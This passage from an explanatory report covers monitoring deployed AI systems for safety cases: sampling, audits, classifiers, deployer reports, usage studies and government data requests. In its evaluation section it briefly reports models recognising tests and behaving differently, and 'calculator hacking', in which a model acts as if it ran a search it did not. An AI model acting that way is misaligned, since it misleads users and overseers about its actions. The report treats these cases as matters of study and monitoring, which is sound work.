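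Suppose clinics with 40% of the consultations send complete records, and 0.5% of those consultations concern children. Those child consultations make up 0.4 × 0.5% = 0.2% of all consultations. The overall share could then be anywhere from 0.2%, if the other clinics see no children, to 60.2%, if they see only children. The records can't narrow this range, however many consultations they contain.

*Missing data as data* illustrates the same problem with a survey in which nobody reports a burglary. This is reassuring if 99% of the population answered, but much less so if only 10% did. If the share at the triage assistant's reporting clinics were 0.5%, coverage would have to be about 99.5% for the worst case to fall below 1%.

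The worst case is absurd here, since no ordinary clinic sees only children. A more useful figure is the share of children's consultations at the non-reporting clinics that would push the overall share above the 1% ceiling. These clinics account for 60% of all consultations, so the ceiling is exceeded if more than about 1.3% of their consultations concern children. That is less than three times the share at the reporting clinics, and a difference of that size seems quite possible.

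The vendor can try to correct for the difference by weighting. Suppose that 10% of consultations at the reporting clinics take place at clinics that open at weekends, and 3.2% of those concern children. The other 90% take place at weekday-only clinics, where 0.2% concern children. Together these give the 0.5% above. If the vendor knows from opening hours that half of the consultations at non-reporting clinics take place at weekend clinics, it can apply the same two rates to them and get 1.7%. The overall estimate is then 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 1.7% = 1.2%, which is above the ceiling.

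Weighting assumes that weekend clinics that don't send records resemble those that do, which may not be true. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how volunteers can distort drug studies, for example because people who look after their health are more willing to take part. Clinics might differ in a similar way. A clinic that knowingly breaks the vendor's conditions by using the assistant for children has a reason to withhold its records, and its opening hours won't reveal this.

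A random audit avoids this assumption. Suppose the vendor draws 1,200 consultations at random from all the silent clinics, obtains every record, and finds 36 children. Weighting would have predicted about 20. The share of children is therefore about 3% in the silent clinics and about 2.0% overall, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.7% for the overall share. A fairly small audit has narrowed the range from 60 percentage points to little more than one. But the vendor has to obtain nearly all the records it draws, because if it audits only the clinics that agree, its sample is again made up of volunteers.

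Each visit costs money, so auditors would rather take many records from a few clinics than a few records from many. This makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose the silent clinics are all about the same size, and 5% of them are family clinics where half the consultations concern children, while the rest see almost no children. Children then account for about 2.5% of consultations across the silent clinics. An auditor who takes 40 records from each of 30 randomly chosen clinics also ends up with 1,200 records, but has a 21% chance of missing the family clinics altogether. In that case the auditor should apply the rule of three to the 30 clinics, not the 1,200 consultations, and can conclude only that at most about 10% of the silent clinics are family clinics.

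The vendor can avoid this with a stratified sample, sorting the clinics by type and visiting some of each. If half its records come from family clinics, about a quarter of the patients in the sample will be children. The vendor then has to weight the results by the family clinics' real share of consultations, 5%, which brings the estimate back to about 2.5%.

### Checking every month

A vendor that checks its data repeatedly will eventually get a false alarm. Suppose the true share of children is exactly 1%, and the vendor samples 3,000 consultations every month and treats 40 or more children as a breach. The chance of a false alarm is then slightly under 5% each month. At 5%, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. The risk is much lower if the true share is well below 1%.

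One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 12 checks, which raises the limit from 40 children to 46 but makes the vendor slower to notice a real breach. If the true share is 1.5%, a monthly sample exceeds the old limit about 80% of the time and the new one about 47%. Over three months, the vendor still has about an 85% chance of noticing the breach with the new limit.

Alternatively, the vendor could pool all the data since release. This reduces random variation but can hide a recent change. If children made up 0.5% of the sample for eleven months and 3% in the twelfth, the average for the year would be 0.7%, still within the ceiling.

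Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, try to get the benefits of both. They describe confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s contradict it, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. It found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. (They then add some uncertainty by hand, since the test data might be poor.)

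Once the software is in use, Herd and colleagues count successes and failures over successive periods. A period without violations raises belief gradually, but a violation moves some of the belief to disbelief at once. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual rules of probability, which they accept because they want a quick response to danger. Like the monthly limit of 40 children, the method will sometimes overreact to chance. They demonstrate it only in a driving simulator, and they assume that the periods are independent. That assumption would be doubtful for the clinics, where the same parents may come back month after month.

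Not every indicator needs a monthly check. Herd and colleagues distinguish three kinds of indicator: those that produce a steady stream of data, those that need updating after a particular event, such as a major software release, and those that need only an occasional review. The share of children is of the first kind. An update to the laboratory's model should prompt immediate new tests of the assistant, while an annual review may be enough to judge whether the old test records still resemble the clinics' patients. Rao and colleagues' participants did not agree on how often to monitor, and the right frequency probably depends on how much harm could occur between checks.

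### When software does the counting

Looking up ages by hand is slow, so the vendor may prefer a classifier, a program that predicts from each session whether the patient is a child. Suppose it flags 90% of the sessions about children and wrongly flags 2% of those about adults. If the clinics are exactly at the 1% ceiling, 100,000 consultations include 1,000 children, and the classifier flags 900 of them along with 1,980 of the 99,000 adults. That makes 2,880 flags, or 2.88% of consultations, and the vendor may wrongly conclude that the true share is nearly three times the ceiling.

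The vendor can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. But the answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were 1% instead of 2%, the same number of flags would mean a true share of 2.1%. The vendor would need around 75,000 hand-checked adult sessions to measure a false alarm rate of about 2% to within a tenth of a percentage point. Rao and colleagues cite research on how correct labels like these are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use.

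Classifier errors also distort comparisons between groups. Hammad and colleagues note that random errors in classifying patients tend to make a drug's harms look smaller than they are. In the triage example, only 31% of the flagged sessions concern children. If the assistant fails in 100 of every 100,000 consultations about children and 1 of every 100,000 about adults, it will fail in about 32 of every 100,000 flagged sessions. The vendor would then estimate the failure rate for children at about a third of its true value.

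It is often better to have the classifier sort the sessions and then have people check a sample from each group. If a reviewer checks 300 of the 2,880 flagged sessions and finds that 94 concern a child, then about 900 of all the flagged sessions do. About 1 in 1,000 unflagged sessions concerns a child, so a random sample of 3,000 should contain about three. Adding the estimates for the two groups gives roughly 1,000 sessions that concern a child, without relying on the classifier's error rates. The reviewer still needs access to the clinics' files, because in many sessions nobody will have typed an age.

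### What happens after a breach

Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants found it unclear what to do once monitoring detects a problem. Time spent deciding can harm patients. If children make up 6% of the triage consultations instead of 1%, the assistant fails about five more times a month, so three months of discussion would mean about 15 more urgent cases given a routine appointment.

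Ratiu and colleagues divide the possible responses to a breach into changes to the safety case and its indicators, changes to the way people operate the system, and changes to the system itself. Changes to operation are usually the fastest. A company with a fleet of self-driving cars can lower their speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in the extreme, take them all off the road. Lee and colleagues want the developer to declare its acceptable limits in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. A plan for the triage assistant might look like this:

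| Monthly result | Response |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer children among 3,000 patients | None |
| 21 to 45 | Draw a larger sample and ask the clinics with the most children why |
| 46 or more | Within a week, ask for the patient's age at the start of each session and send under-16s to reception. Then test the assistant on children's records |
| Clinics supply less than 95% of the sampled records | Treat as a possible breach and audit the missing clinics |

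Asking for the patient's age also gives the vendor better data, although some parents will lie to get an answer. The tests on children's records take longer, but they could justify a higher ceiling. For example, if the assistant failed with children no more often than with adults, the vendor could remove the ceiling. Without such evidence, raising the ceiling to match the observed share would leave the failure rate as high as before.

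Without the last row, a clinic could avoid a breach by sending nothing. Even 95% is not very strict, since the 150 missing records could involve far more children than the 30 the ceiling allows.

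## What developers can observe without asking the deployer

The triage vendor needs the clinics' files to learn a patient's age, but it can count Saturday sessions and measure how long each session lasted on its own. The laboratory whose model the assistant uses also learns something from every request the vendor sends. How much they learn depends on what their contracts let them keep and how well software can interpret conversations that no person reads.

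### Requests, accounts and classifiers

A developer that hosts its own model can record which account sent each request, when it arrived, how long the reply was and whether the model used any tools. Staff can count these records, called metadata, without seeing what anyone wrote. Metadata might also hint at a change in how many patients are children. In the earlier example, weekend clinics saw far more children than weekday ones, so a jump in Saturday sessions would be a reason to check patients' ages before the next monthly sample.

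The laboratory learns less from its metadata. The vendor's software reaches the model through an API, an interface for programs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session. Suppose a triage consultation takes six requests, so that 100,000 consultations produce 600,000. If the vendor redesigns the assistant to ask one more question, the laboratory will count 700,000 requests, which looks the same as a 17% increase in patients.

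Account records show who the customer is, or claims to be. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT use by country and age group, but it has ages only for users who chose to give them. For the triage assistant, the account holder's age would not help, because the laboratory's account holder is the vendor. Even if a parent held the account, the parent's age would be little guide to the child's.

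Developers also run misuse classifiers, programs that score requests or replies for signs of a forbidden use. In the misuse example, these classifiers would supply the count of flagged accounts. But a classifier detects only the kinds of misuse its designers anticipated, and it can miss a pattern that no single conversation reveals. With the help of Clio, a system for summarising large numbers of conversations, Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that used the free version of its Claude model to write spam for search engines.

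### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies conversations without having its staff read them. Clio works in six steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out anything private. Ordinary software handles simple questions, such as how many messages there were.
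2. Another program turns each answer about the topic into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm groups the ones that lie close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
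5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse on a map and colour by, for example, growth or misuse score.

To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

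Clio is useful for a safety case mainly because nobody has to list the uses in advance. If many patients reached the triage assistant through a relative, a group such as "describing a family member's symptoms" might appear on the map, and the vendor would learn of an assumption it had forgotten to write down. Clio can also expose errors in a misuse classifier. If a group's description sounds harmful but its conversations have low misuse scores, the classifier is probably missing misuse.

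Clio is less suited to checking the 1% ceiling on children. It groups conversations by topic, so sessions about children would be scattered across topics such as fevers, rashes and coughs. The vendor would do better to have the model answer a fixed question about each session, with "under 16", "16 or over" and "can't tell" as the options, and count the answers. The "can't tell" option is important because models may otherwise guess. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer about every conversation if the question demands one, even when nothing in the conversation supports it. The vendor would also have to correct the count for the model's errors, as with any classifier.

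The minimum group size could also hide consultations about children. Suppose the minimum is 50 and the vendor runs the system on a sample of 3,000 consultations. If exactly 1% of consultations are about children, the sample would contain about 30, which the system would discard. The vendor would have to run the system on all 100,000 consultations instead, which would cost little.

### What published usage studies can test

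*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a similar automated pipeline on OpenAI's consumer product, which about 10% of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025. HBS AI Institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million for the whole analysis. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming was a fairly small share. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*.

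A study like this can test assumptions about tasks. If OpenAI had written a safety case assuming that people use ChatGPT mostly for work, the study would have refuted that assumption. Changes in use over time are as useful to measure as use at one point in time, because they show how quickly an operational profile can go out of date. But the study could not test assumptions about children or professional settings. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the study left out under-18s, people who were not logged in, and business and education accounts.

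OpenAI updates its figures regularly, and the latest figures go up to September 2026. They still cover only individual plans, but they can show professional use too. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI found that health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work tasks on these plans. A developer whose safety case excludes medical diagnosis would want to know whether those users were also asking for diagnoses.

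*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) did include organisations. It studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating programming and other computer work to AI agents, which take actions rather than just answer. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, doubling about every nine weeks, so a safety case that assumed a fixed volume of use would soon have been out of date. More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week, and growth was fastest among people who were not developers.

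The researchers sorted users into types by having a classifier label their requests. They checked it on a small sample of OpenAI employees, and it matched the job titles of more than 90% of both the engineers and the sales staff. This is a good check, but developers can only run it where they already know who the users are.

Johnston and colleagues also compared OpenAI's workers with its customers. Among people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of individual users and 17.3% of organisational users had used Codex, but almost all OpenAI workers had. A developer can study its own staff more easily than any other users, so it may base its assumptions about customers on them. In this case, that would have greatly overestimated the share of customers who used Codex.

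These studies contain little about supervision, which was the main subject of Anthropic's study of agents. The company analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its API. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. The company also examined sessions of Claude Code, its own programming agent, and it can follow these sessions from start to finish.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned this off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, but acknowledges that they may instead be giving it harder tasks. If a safety case assumed that a person approves every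 action, that assumption would be false for a large share of sessions, and the developer could find this out from its own logs.

The API results are harder to interpret. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and 0.8% of calls seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Claude classified each call from the surrounding text, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates as upper bounds. But Anthropic also says that a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, so the 73% could be too low as well as too high.

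Counting tool calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them. If a programming task takes 200 calls and a triage booking takes one, programming would account for more than 99% of calls even if customers ran equal numbers of both. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, but presumably a smaller share of tasks.

In these studies, the company both held the data and chose the questions. For Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR wrote their own questions, and Anthropic ran each set on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such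 tasks for themselves, so any safety case that assumes this needs rechecking. The figure depends on what Claude counted as consequential, which nobody could check by reading the conversations. Anthropic removed the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading results.

### The trade-off between privacy and detail

Clio treats information as private if it could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees. Many clinics are about that size. A vendor that followed the same rule could learn that the assistant is being used with too many children, but not which clinics are responsible, so it couldn't ask them why. Anthropic must have been able to trace its spam accounts, since it banned them. A vendor might similarly use anonymous summaries for routine monitoring and let a few named staff look further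 after a breach.

Before releasing the results of the three outside studies, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The team identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. This will protect people better, but it will also remove more of the rare uses, which may account for most of the risk in a safety case.

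Removing small groups does not always hide them. If 98% of the vendor's sessions fall under "16 or over" and 1% under "can't tell", anyone can work out that the missing 1% were under 16.

Clio's protections are also informal. Tamkin and colleagues say they rely on several imperfect layers because mathematical guarantees of privacy are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial College audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic accepts that such attacks pose some risk, but considers them too difficult in practice to be worth the effort. A triage vendor would be prudent to side with Annamalai and colleagues and keep even the summaries inside the company, because all its sessions contain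 symptoms.

### Evaluations built from real conversations

Logs can also help a developer test a model before release. Laboratory tests usually use questions that somebody wrote or chose for their difficulty, so they show how a model can fail but not how often it will fail after release. Models can detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an attempt at OpenAI to avoid both problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the new model had used. They used the proportion of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. In the failure-rate formula,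 the conversations supply the shares and the new model's replies supply the failure rates, so nobody has to estimate the shares separately.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at what happened. They could compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for the usual tests.

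The forecasts did less well against the simple guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. The largest error was for a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

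Most of the large errors arose because the test setup did not reproduce the real service closely enough. Changes in what users asked mattered less, and without the setup problems the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the operational profile of one chatbot release is a reasonable guide to the next, which is encouraging for safety cases. Williams and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold if a new model can do things the old one couldn't, since people will then ask for different things.

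The method largely solved the problem of models recognising tests. When asked whether a conversation was a test, a model labelled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

The triage vendor could use the same method whenever the laboratory updates its model. It could replay last month's consultations through the new version, have clinicians judge a sample of the recommendations, and compare the results with the old version's before any patient sees the new one. It could also replay the sessions about children, for whom it has no test data. With 1,000 such sessions and no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate for children. That is far better than having no limit, though it is above the 1 in 1,000 assumed in the earlier example.

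Simulation is still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, simulating a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing one. The method also misses whatever the logs leave out. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attached files, so the simulation included no uploaded photos, such as pictures of rashes.

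Outside researchers usually can't get real conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A regulator or a vendor without logs could use WildChat for a rough first estimate.

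### Where the logs stop

Most of these studies leave out the customers that matter most to a safety case for professional use. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business and API customers, and customers with "zero retention" terms, under which the developer does not keep what they send. The 2026 studies by outside researchers also excluded business and API customers. A clinic, bank or airline is likely to be in one of these groups.

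How much the laboratory can see depends on where the model runs and what the contracts allow.

| Arrangement | What the laboratory can probably count | Who could see more |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor uses the laboratory's own API | Requests, replies and tool calls, but not sessions | The vendor |
| Another company's cloud hosts the model | Whatever the host agrees to pass on, perhaps only total volume | The host, within its promises to customers, and the vendor |
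| The laboratory may not keep requests | Totals that it computes while answering, if the contract allows them | The vendor |
| The model runs on the clinic's own servers under licence | Licences sold, and any counts the software sends back | The clinic |
| The vendor downloads an open-weight model | Downloads | The vendor, or whoever runs the model |

The last row is the least informative, because one download might serve a million patients or none. The middle rows leave more room for negotiation. For instance, a misuse classifier can score each request as it passes through and count those that look suspicious, without storing any text. The laboratory would then have no requests to examine if the count rose. For models on another company's cloud, Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask hosts for usage volume by industry and region. These figures contain no prompts, but they could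 reveal gaps in the market to competitors, and the law may restrict sending them abroad. If they showed that hospitals accounted for a tenth of a model's use, the laboratory would at least know that its exclusion of medical diagnosis needed checking.

The missing use probably differs from the use the laboratory can see. Someone planning fraud has a reason to choose a model that runs on their own computer, and a hospital has a reason to pay for a contract under which nobody keeps its patients' data. If so, the logs will underrepresent the worst users and the most sensitive tasks, and a larger sample won't correct this, as with the silent clinics.

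Even complete logs omit what happens outside the software. Anthropic could see agents placing orders to trade cryptocurrency, but not whether anyone carried out the trades. Likewise, the triage vendor can see that a clinician clicked "approve", but not whether the clinician read anything.

Users' reactions fill a little of this gap. OpenAI used AI models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had soured, and the assistant was about twice as likely to have broken the company's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others. But this only works when the user notices that something is wrong. If an assistant gives a child with meningitis a routine appointment, the relieved parent may thank it and close the window. The vendor's log would then show a short, friendly session, and only the hospital that admitted the child that night would have a record of the mistake.

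## Getting reports from deployers

The hospital that admitted the child with meningitis has no contract with the triage vendor and may not know that the assistant exists. The clinic has a contract with the vendor and holds the patient's file, so the vendor would start there. The vendor has at least seven ways to get information from clinics and would probably need several, because they are suited to testing different assumptions.

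| Instrument | What the clinic sends | Main cost | How a clinic can mislead the vendor | Assumptions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause with audits | The reports that the clause names, and files for an auditor | Negotiation and visits | Tidy up before the visit | Supervision, tasks |
| Periodic return | A few counts each month | Staff time | Copy last month's figures | Tasks, volume, tools |
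| Survey | Answers from staff | A few minutes per person | Let the manager answer for everyone | Supervision |
| Log sample | Sessions with names removed | Removing the names | Leave out embarrassing sessions | Tasks, tools |
| Check at sign-up | Licence and intended use | Very little | Describe whatever use will get approval | Users, tools |
| Complaints channel | Accounts of single cases | Someone to read them | Not tell patients about it | Ones that nobody wrote down |
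| Third party that pools data | Records, to an outside body | Staff and secure storage | Withhold the worst records | Rare situations and failure rates |

### Clauses, audits and sign-up checks

A contract clause gives the vendor a right to information, but a vague clause is of little use. If the clinic only has to report "relevant safety information", it can decide that nothing was relevant. A better clause defines each figure the clinic must report, sets a deadline and specifies what the vendor may do if the clinic doesn't report. The laboratory has no agreement with the clinics, so it can only require the vendor to put the same terms into its contracts with them.

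*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends contracts for sharing data along the chain. It suggests that companies that deploy applications may be best placed to collect usage information, and model developers best placed to combine and publish it.

A right to audit lets the vendor compare a clinic's reports with its files. Suppose the vendor has 200 clinics, 20 of them misreport, and it audits 10 clinics a year at random. It has about a 66% chance of visiting at least one of the 20, so it will probably learn that misreporting happens. But each clinic has only a 5% chance of being audited in any year, which is a weak deterrent. The vendor could choose some clinics at random and others because their figures look odd. It should also examine records from before it announced the visit, since clinicians may start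 reading recommendations again once they know about the audit.

Checks at sign-up take little extra effort because the clinic has to fill in forms anyway. The vendor can ask for the clinic's licence and opening hours, whether it treats children, and which systems it will connect to the assistant. Even true answers go out of date. If 2% of clinics change something relevant each month, more than a fifth will have changed something after a year. The laboratory has the same problem with vendors, since one that signed up to build a booking tool may have added triage later.

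### Surveys and complaints

A survey is the simplest way to ask about supervision, because clinicians know whether they read the recommendations. But a participant in one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues summarise said people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy. A survey about supervision may have the opposite bias, because clinicians who don't read the recommendations may be less likely to respond. Suppose 20% of clinicians habitually approve recommendations unread. If only a quarter of them answer the survey, compared with half of the other clinicians, the survey's estimate will be 11%.

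Clinicians may also lie if they think their manager will see the answers. A survey method called randomised response can address this. Each clinician tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If p is the share of clinicians whose true answer is "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5 + 0.5p. If 60% answer "yes", p is therefore about 20%. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question answered honestly. With 400 clinicians, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 30%, compared with 16% to 24% for the direct question.

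Surveys can also reveal use that the clinic's management doesn't know about. Rao and colleagues describe staff who have access to approved AI tools at work but still use personal accounts on other services for some questions. A clinic has no record of this use, so it can't include it in a monthly return.

Interviews allow more open questions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes questions for people who deploy AI, such as how they trained users, how they monitor performance and how they know when to go back to an earlier model. If a clinic's manager has never considered that last question, the vendor shouldn't count on the clinic to notice a bad update.

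People choose what to report through a complaints channel, so the vendor may hear about problems it didn't think to ask about. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a way to get more than anecdotes from such a channel. An administrator collects reports about a single system from the people it affects, and decides beforehand what pattern across the reports would lead to action. In one example, a hospital system collects reports on an AI scribe, a program that writes up consultations. The hospital system passes what it learns to the scribe's developer and gives clinicians guidelines on use. According to the paper, there is no known public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

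Suppose 5% of triage consultations go through a relative, but 30% of complaints concern such consultations. A consultation through a relative is then about eight times as likely to lead to a complaint as any other ((30/5) / (70/95)). The vendor needs usage data to know the 5% figure. It would also have to check whether the assistant does worse in these consultations, since relatives may be more willing to complain than patients.

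### Log samples and pooled data

If the assistant runs on a clinic's own servers, the vendor can ask for a sample of sessions with identifying details removed. The vendor should draw the sample itself from a list of session numbers, because the clinic would probably choose its tidiest sessions. Removing identifying details from 50 sessions, at five minutes each, takes about four hours. Stein and colleagues warn that a sample becomes biased when users know their data is being shared. Patients with the most sensitive symptoms are presumably the most likely to refuse consent, so the sample would include too few of them.

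A trusted third party, such as a university or a professional association, could collect records from the clinics and give the vendor only totals. Clinics might tell the third party things they would not tell the vendor. If hospitals also took part, it could find the child with meningitis by matching triage recommendations with emergency admissions, which neither the vendor nor a clinic can easily do alone.

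Pooling also helps with rare failures. A vendor with 10,000 consultations a month would need 15 months to collect the 150,000 failure-free consultations that support a rate of 2 in 100,000, but ten such vendors together would need only a month and a half. However, the pooled rate is an average across the ten products, and it would still be 2 in 100,000 if nine of them never failed and the tenth failed in 20 of every 100,000 consultations. Pooling is safer for a component the products share, such as a model from the same laboratory, though each vendor may use the model differently.

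Somebody has to pay the third party. Stein and colleagues point out that monitoring can be poor when industry funds it without the right incentives. A third party that depends on vendors' fees may hesitate to tell a vendor that its product is unsafe.

### A one-page return for the triage assistant

A clinic with 500 consultations a month might send the vendor a return like this:

| Line | Entry for October | Source |
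|---|---|---|
| 1. Consultations by age group | Under 16: 9. 16 to 64: 371. 65 and over: 112. Unknown: 8 | Patients' files |
| 2. Recommendations overridden | 22 of 500 (4.4%), of which 15 made the case more urgent | The vendor's logs, which the clinic corrects |
| 3. Recommendations accepted unread | 7 of 60 (12%) | Six clinicians, answering anonymously about their last ten approvals |
| 4. Connected systems | Patient records. Appointment booking (new this month) | Whoever maintains the clinic's computers |
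| 5. Changes of purpose | School nurses now phone in cases, which reception types into the assistant | Clinic manager |
| 6. Near misses | One. A patient with chest pain got a routine recommendation, and a nurse overruled it | Clinicians |

The vendor has to define a near miss. Here, it is an urgent case in which the assistant recommended a routine appointment but somebody stepped in before harm occurred. Clinics with nothing to report on a line should write "none" rather than leave it blank, because a blank may only mean that nobody checked.

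Nine children out of 500 patients is 1.8%, but this is weak evidence about the clinic's usual share. If the true share were 1%, about 7% of clinics this size would report nine or more in a given month. The changes on lines 4 and 5 are more worrying. School nurses call about children, so line 1 will probably rise, and the new booking link may undermine the clinicians' checks.

The 12% on line 3 already contradicts the assumption that a clinician checks every recommendation. Line 3 also helps the vendor interpret line 2, because a fall in overrides is less reassuring if line 3 also rises. Since 60 approvals is a small sample, the vendor would do better to track line 3 across all the clinics.

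Some clinics may be unable to count ages automatically. They could instead each look up 15 consultations that the vendor picks at random. Across 200 clinics, this gives the 3,000 records the vendor needs for its monthly check. At two minutes a record, each clinic would spend half an hour.

The return should leave out the 1% ceiling, which applies to all the clinics together. For a clinic of this size, 1% is five children, and a clinic that mistook the ceiling for its own limit might stop counting there. The vendor can test for this. If every clinic had a true share of exactly 1%, about 77 of the 200 clinics (38%) would have six or more children in any given month. If the pooled share is close to 1% but no clinic reports more than five, some clinics are probably adjusting their figures.

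### What governments could request

A government could collect some usage data itself. Stein and colleagues offer a preliminary list of nine kinds of data governments could request from AI companies, based mostly on what has been useful in other industries.

| Data | Possible use | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume | See which applications are growing | Coarse, and a survey may be enough | The EU's threshold of 45 million users for online platforms |
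| Volume by sector | Spot over-reliance in critical sectors | May show competitors gaps in the market | US Census Bureau survey of businesses |
| Volume by region | Compare adoption with economic results | Same | Regional figures on digital inclusion |
| Hosts' downtime | Limit the harm from outages | Competition already discourages downtime | UK monitoring of payment companies |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Decide which uses to regulate first | May show competitors gaps in the market | US monitoring of how people use drugs |
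| Use of tools, such as a web browser | Judge how far systems could act alone | Tools may be proprietary | None, as this is specific to AI |
| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Study over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, biased samples | Anonymised payment data in the UK |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and test safeguards | Companies may look less hard, and attackers may learn from the figures | EU reports on content moderation |
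| Incidents | Prevent repeats | Cost, and "incident" is hard to define | Several industries |

These figures would come mostly from hosts, application developers and outside observers rather than deployers. A health regulator could learn from the figures that people use a general chatbot for triage, but not whether a clinician reads the recommendations.

Misuse statistics have a serious drawback for a safety case, because a company that has to report its count of flagged accounts to a government can improve its record by detecting less. In the misuse example, that count was the main check on the assumed number of attempts, so detecting less would make a false assumption look true.

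Governments can ask for data or compel companies to provide it. Payment companies regularly send aggregated figures to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which Stein and colleagues see as a possible model for a voluntary scheme. They also suggest extending the agreements that let the UK and US safety institutes test leading developers' models before release. Voluntary schemes are flexible, but they depend on goodwill, and the companies that cooperate may differ from those that refuse. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that AI companies had declined to commit to voluntarily sharing information with public bodies.

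The model for compulsory reporting is the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the same statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. A similar law could cover the clinics as well as the AI companies. The EU's AI Act already makes some reporting compulsory. Compulsion improves coverage but doesn't make answers accurate, and officials have to know enough to ask precise questions. Stein and colleagues describe learning this as a cycle in which officials request a figure, analyse it, judge whether it was useful and then ask for a better one. It may therefore make sense to start with volunteers and compel the rest once officials know which figures are useful.

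### How little of this happens

Rao and colleagues' report draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025. One had 33 US government staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 members of a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted the statements and excerpts from the literature by theme.

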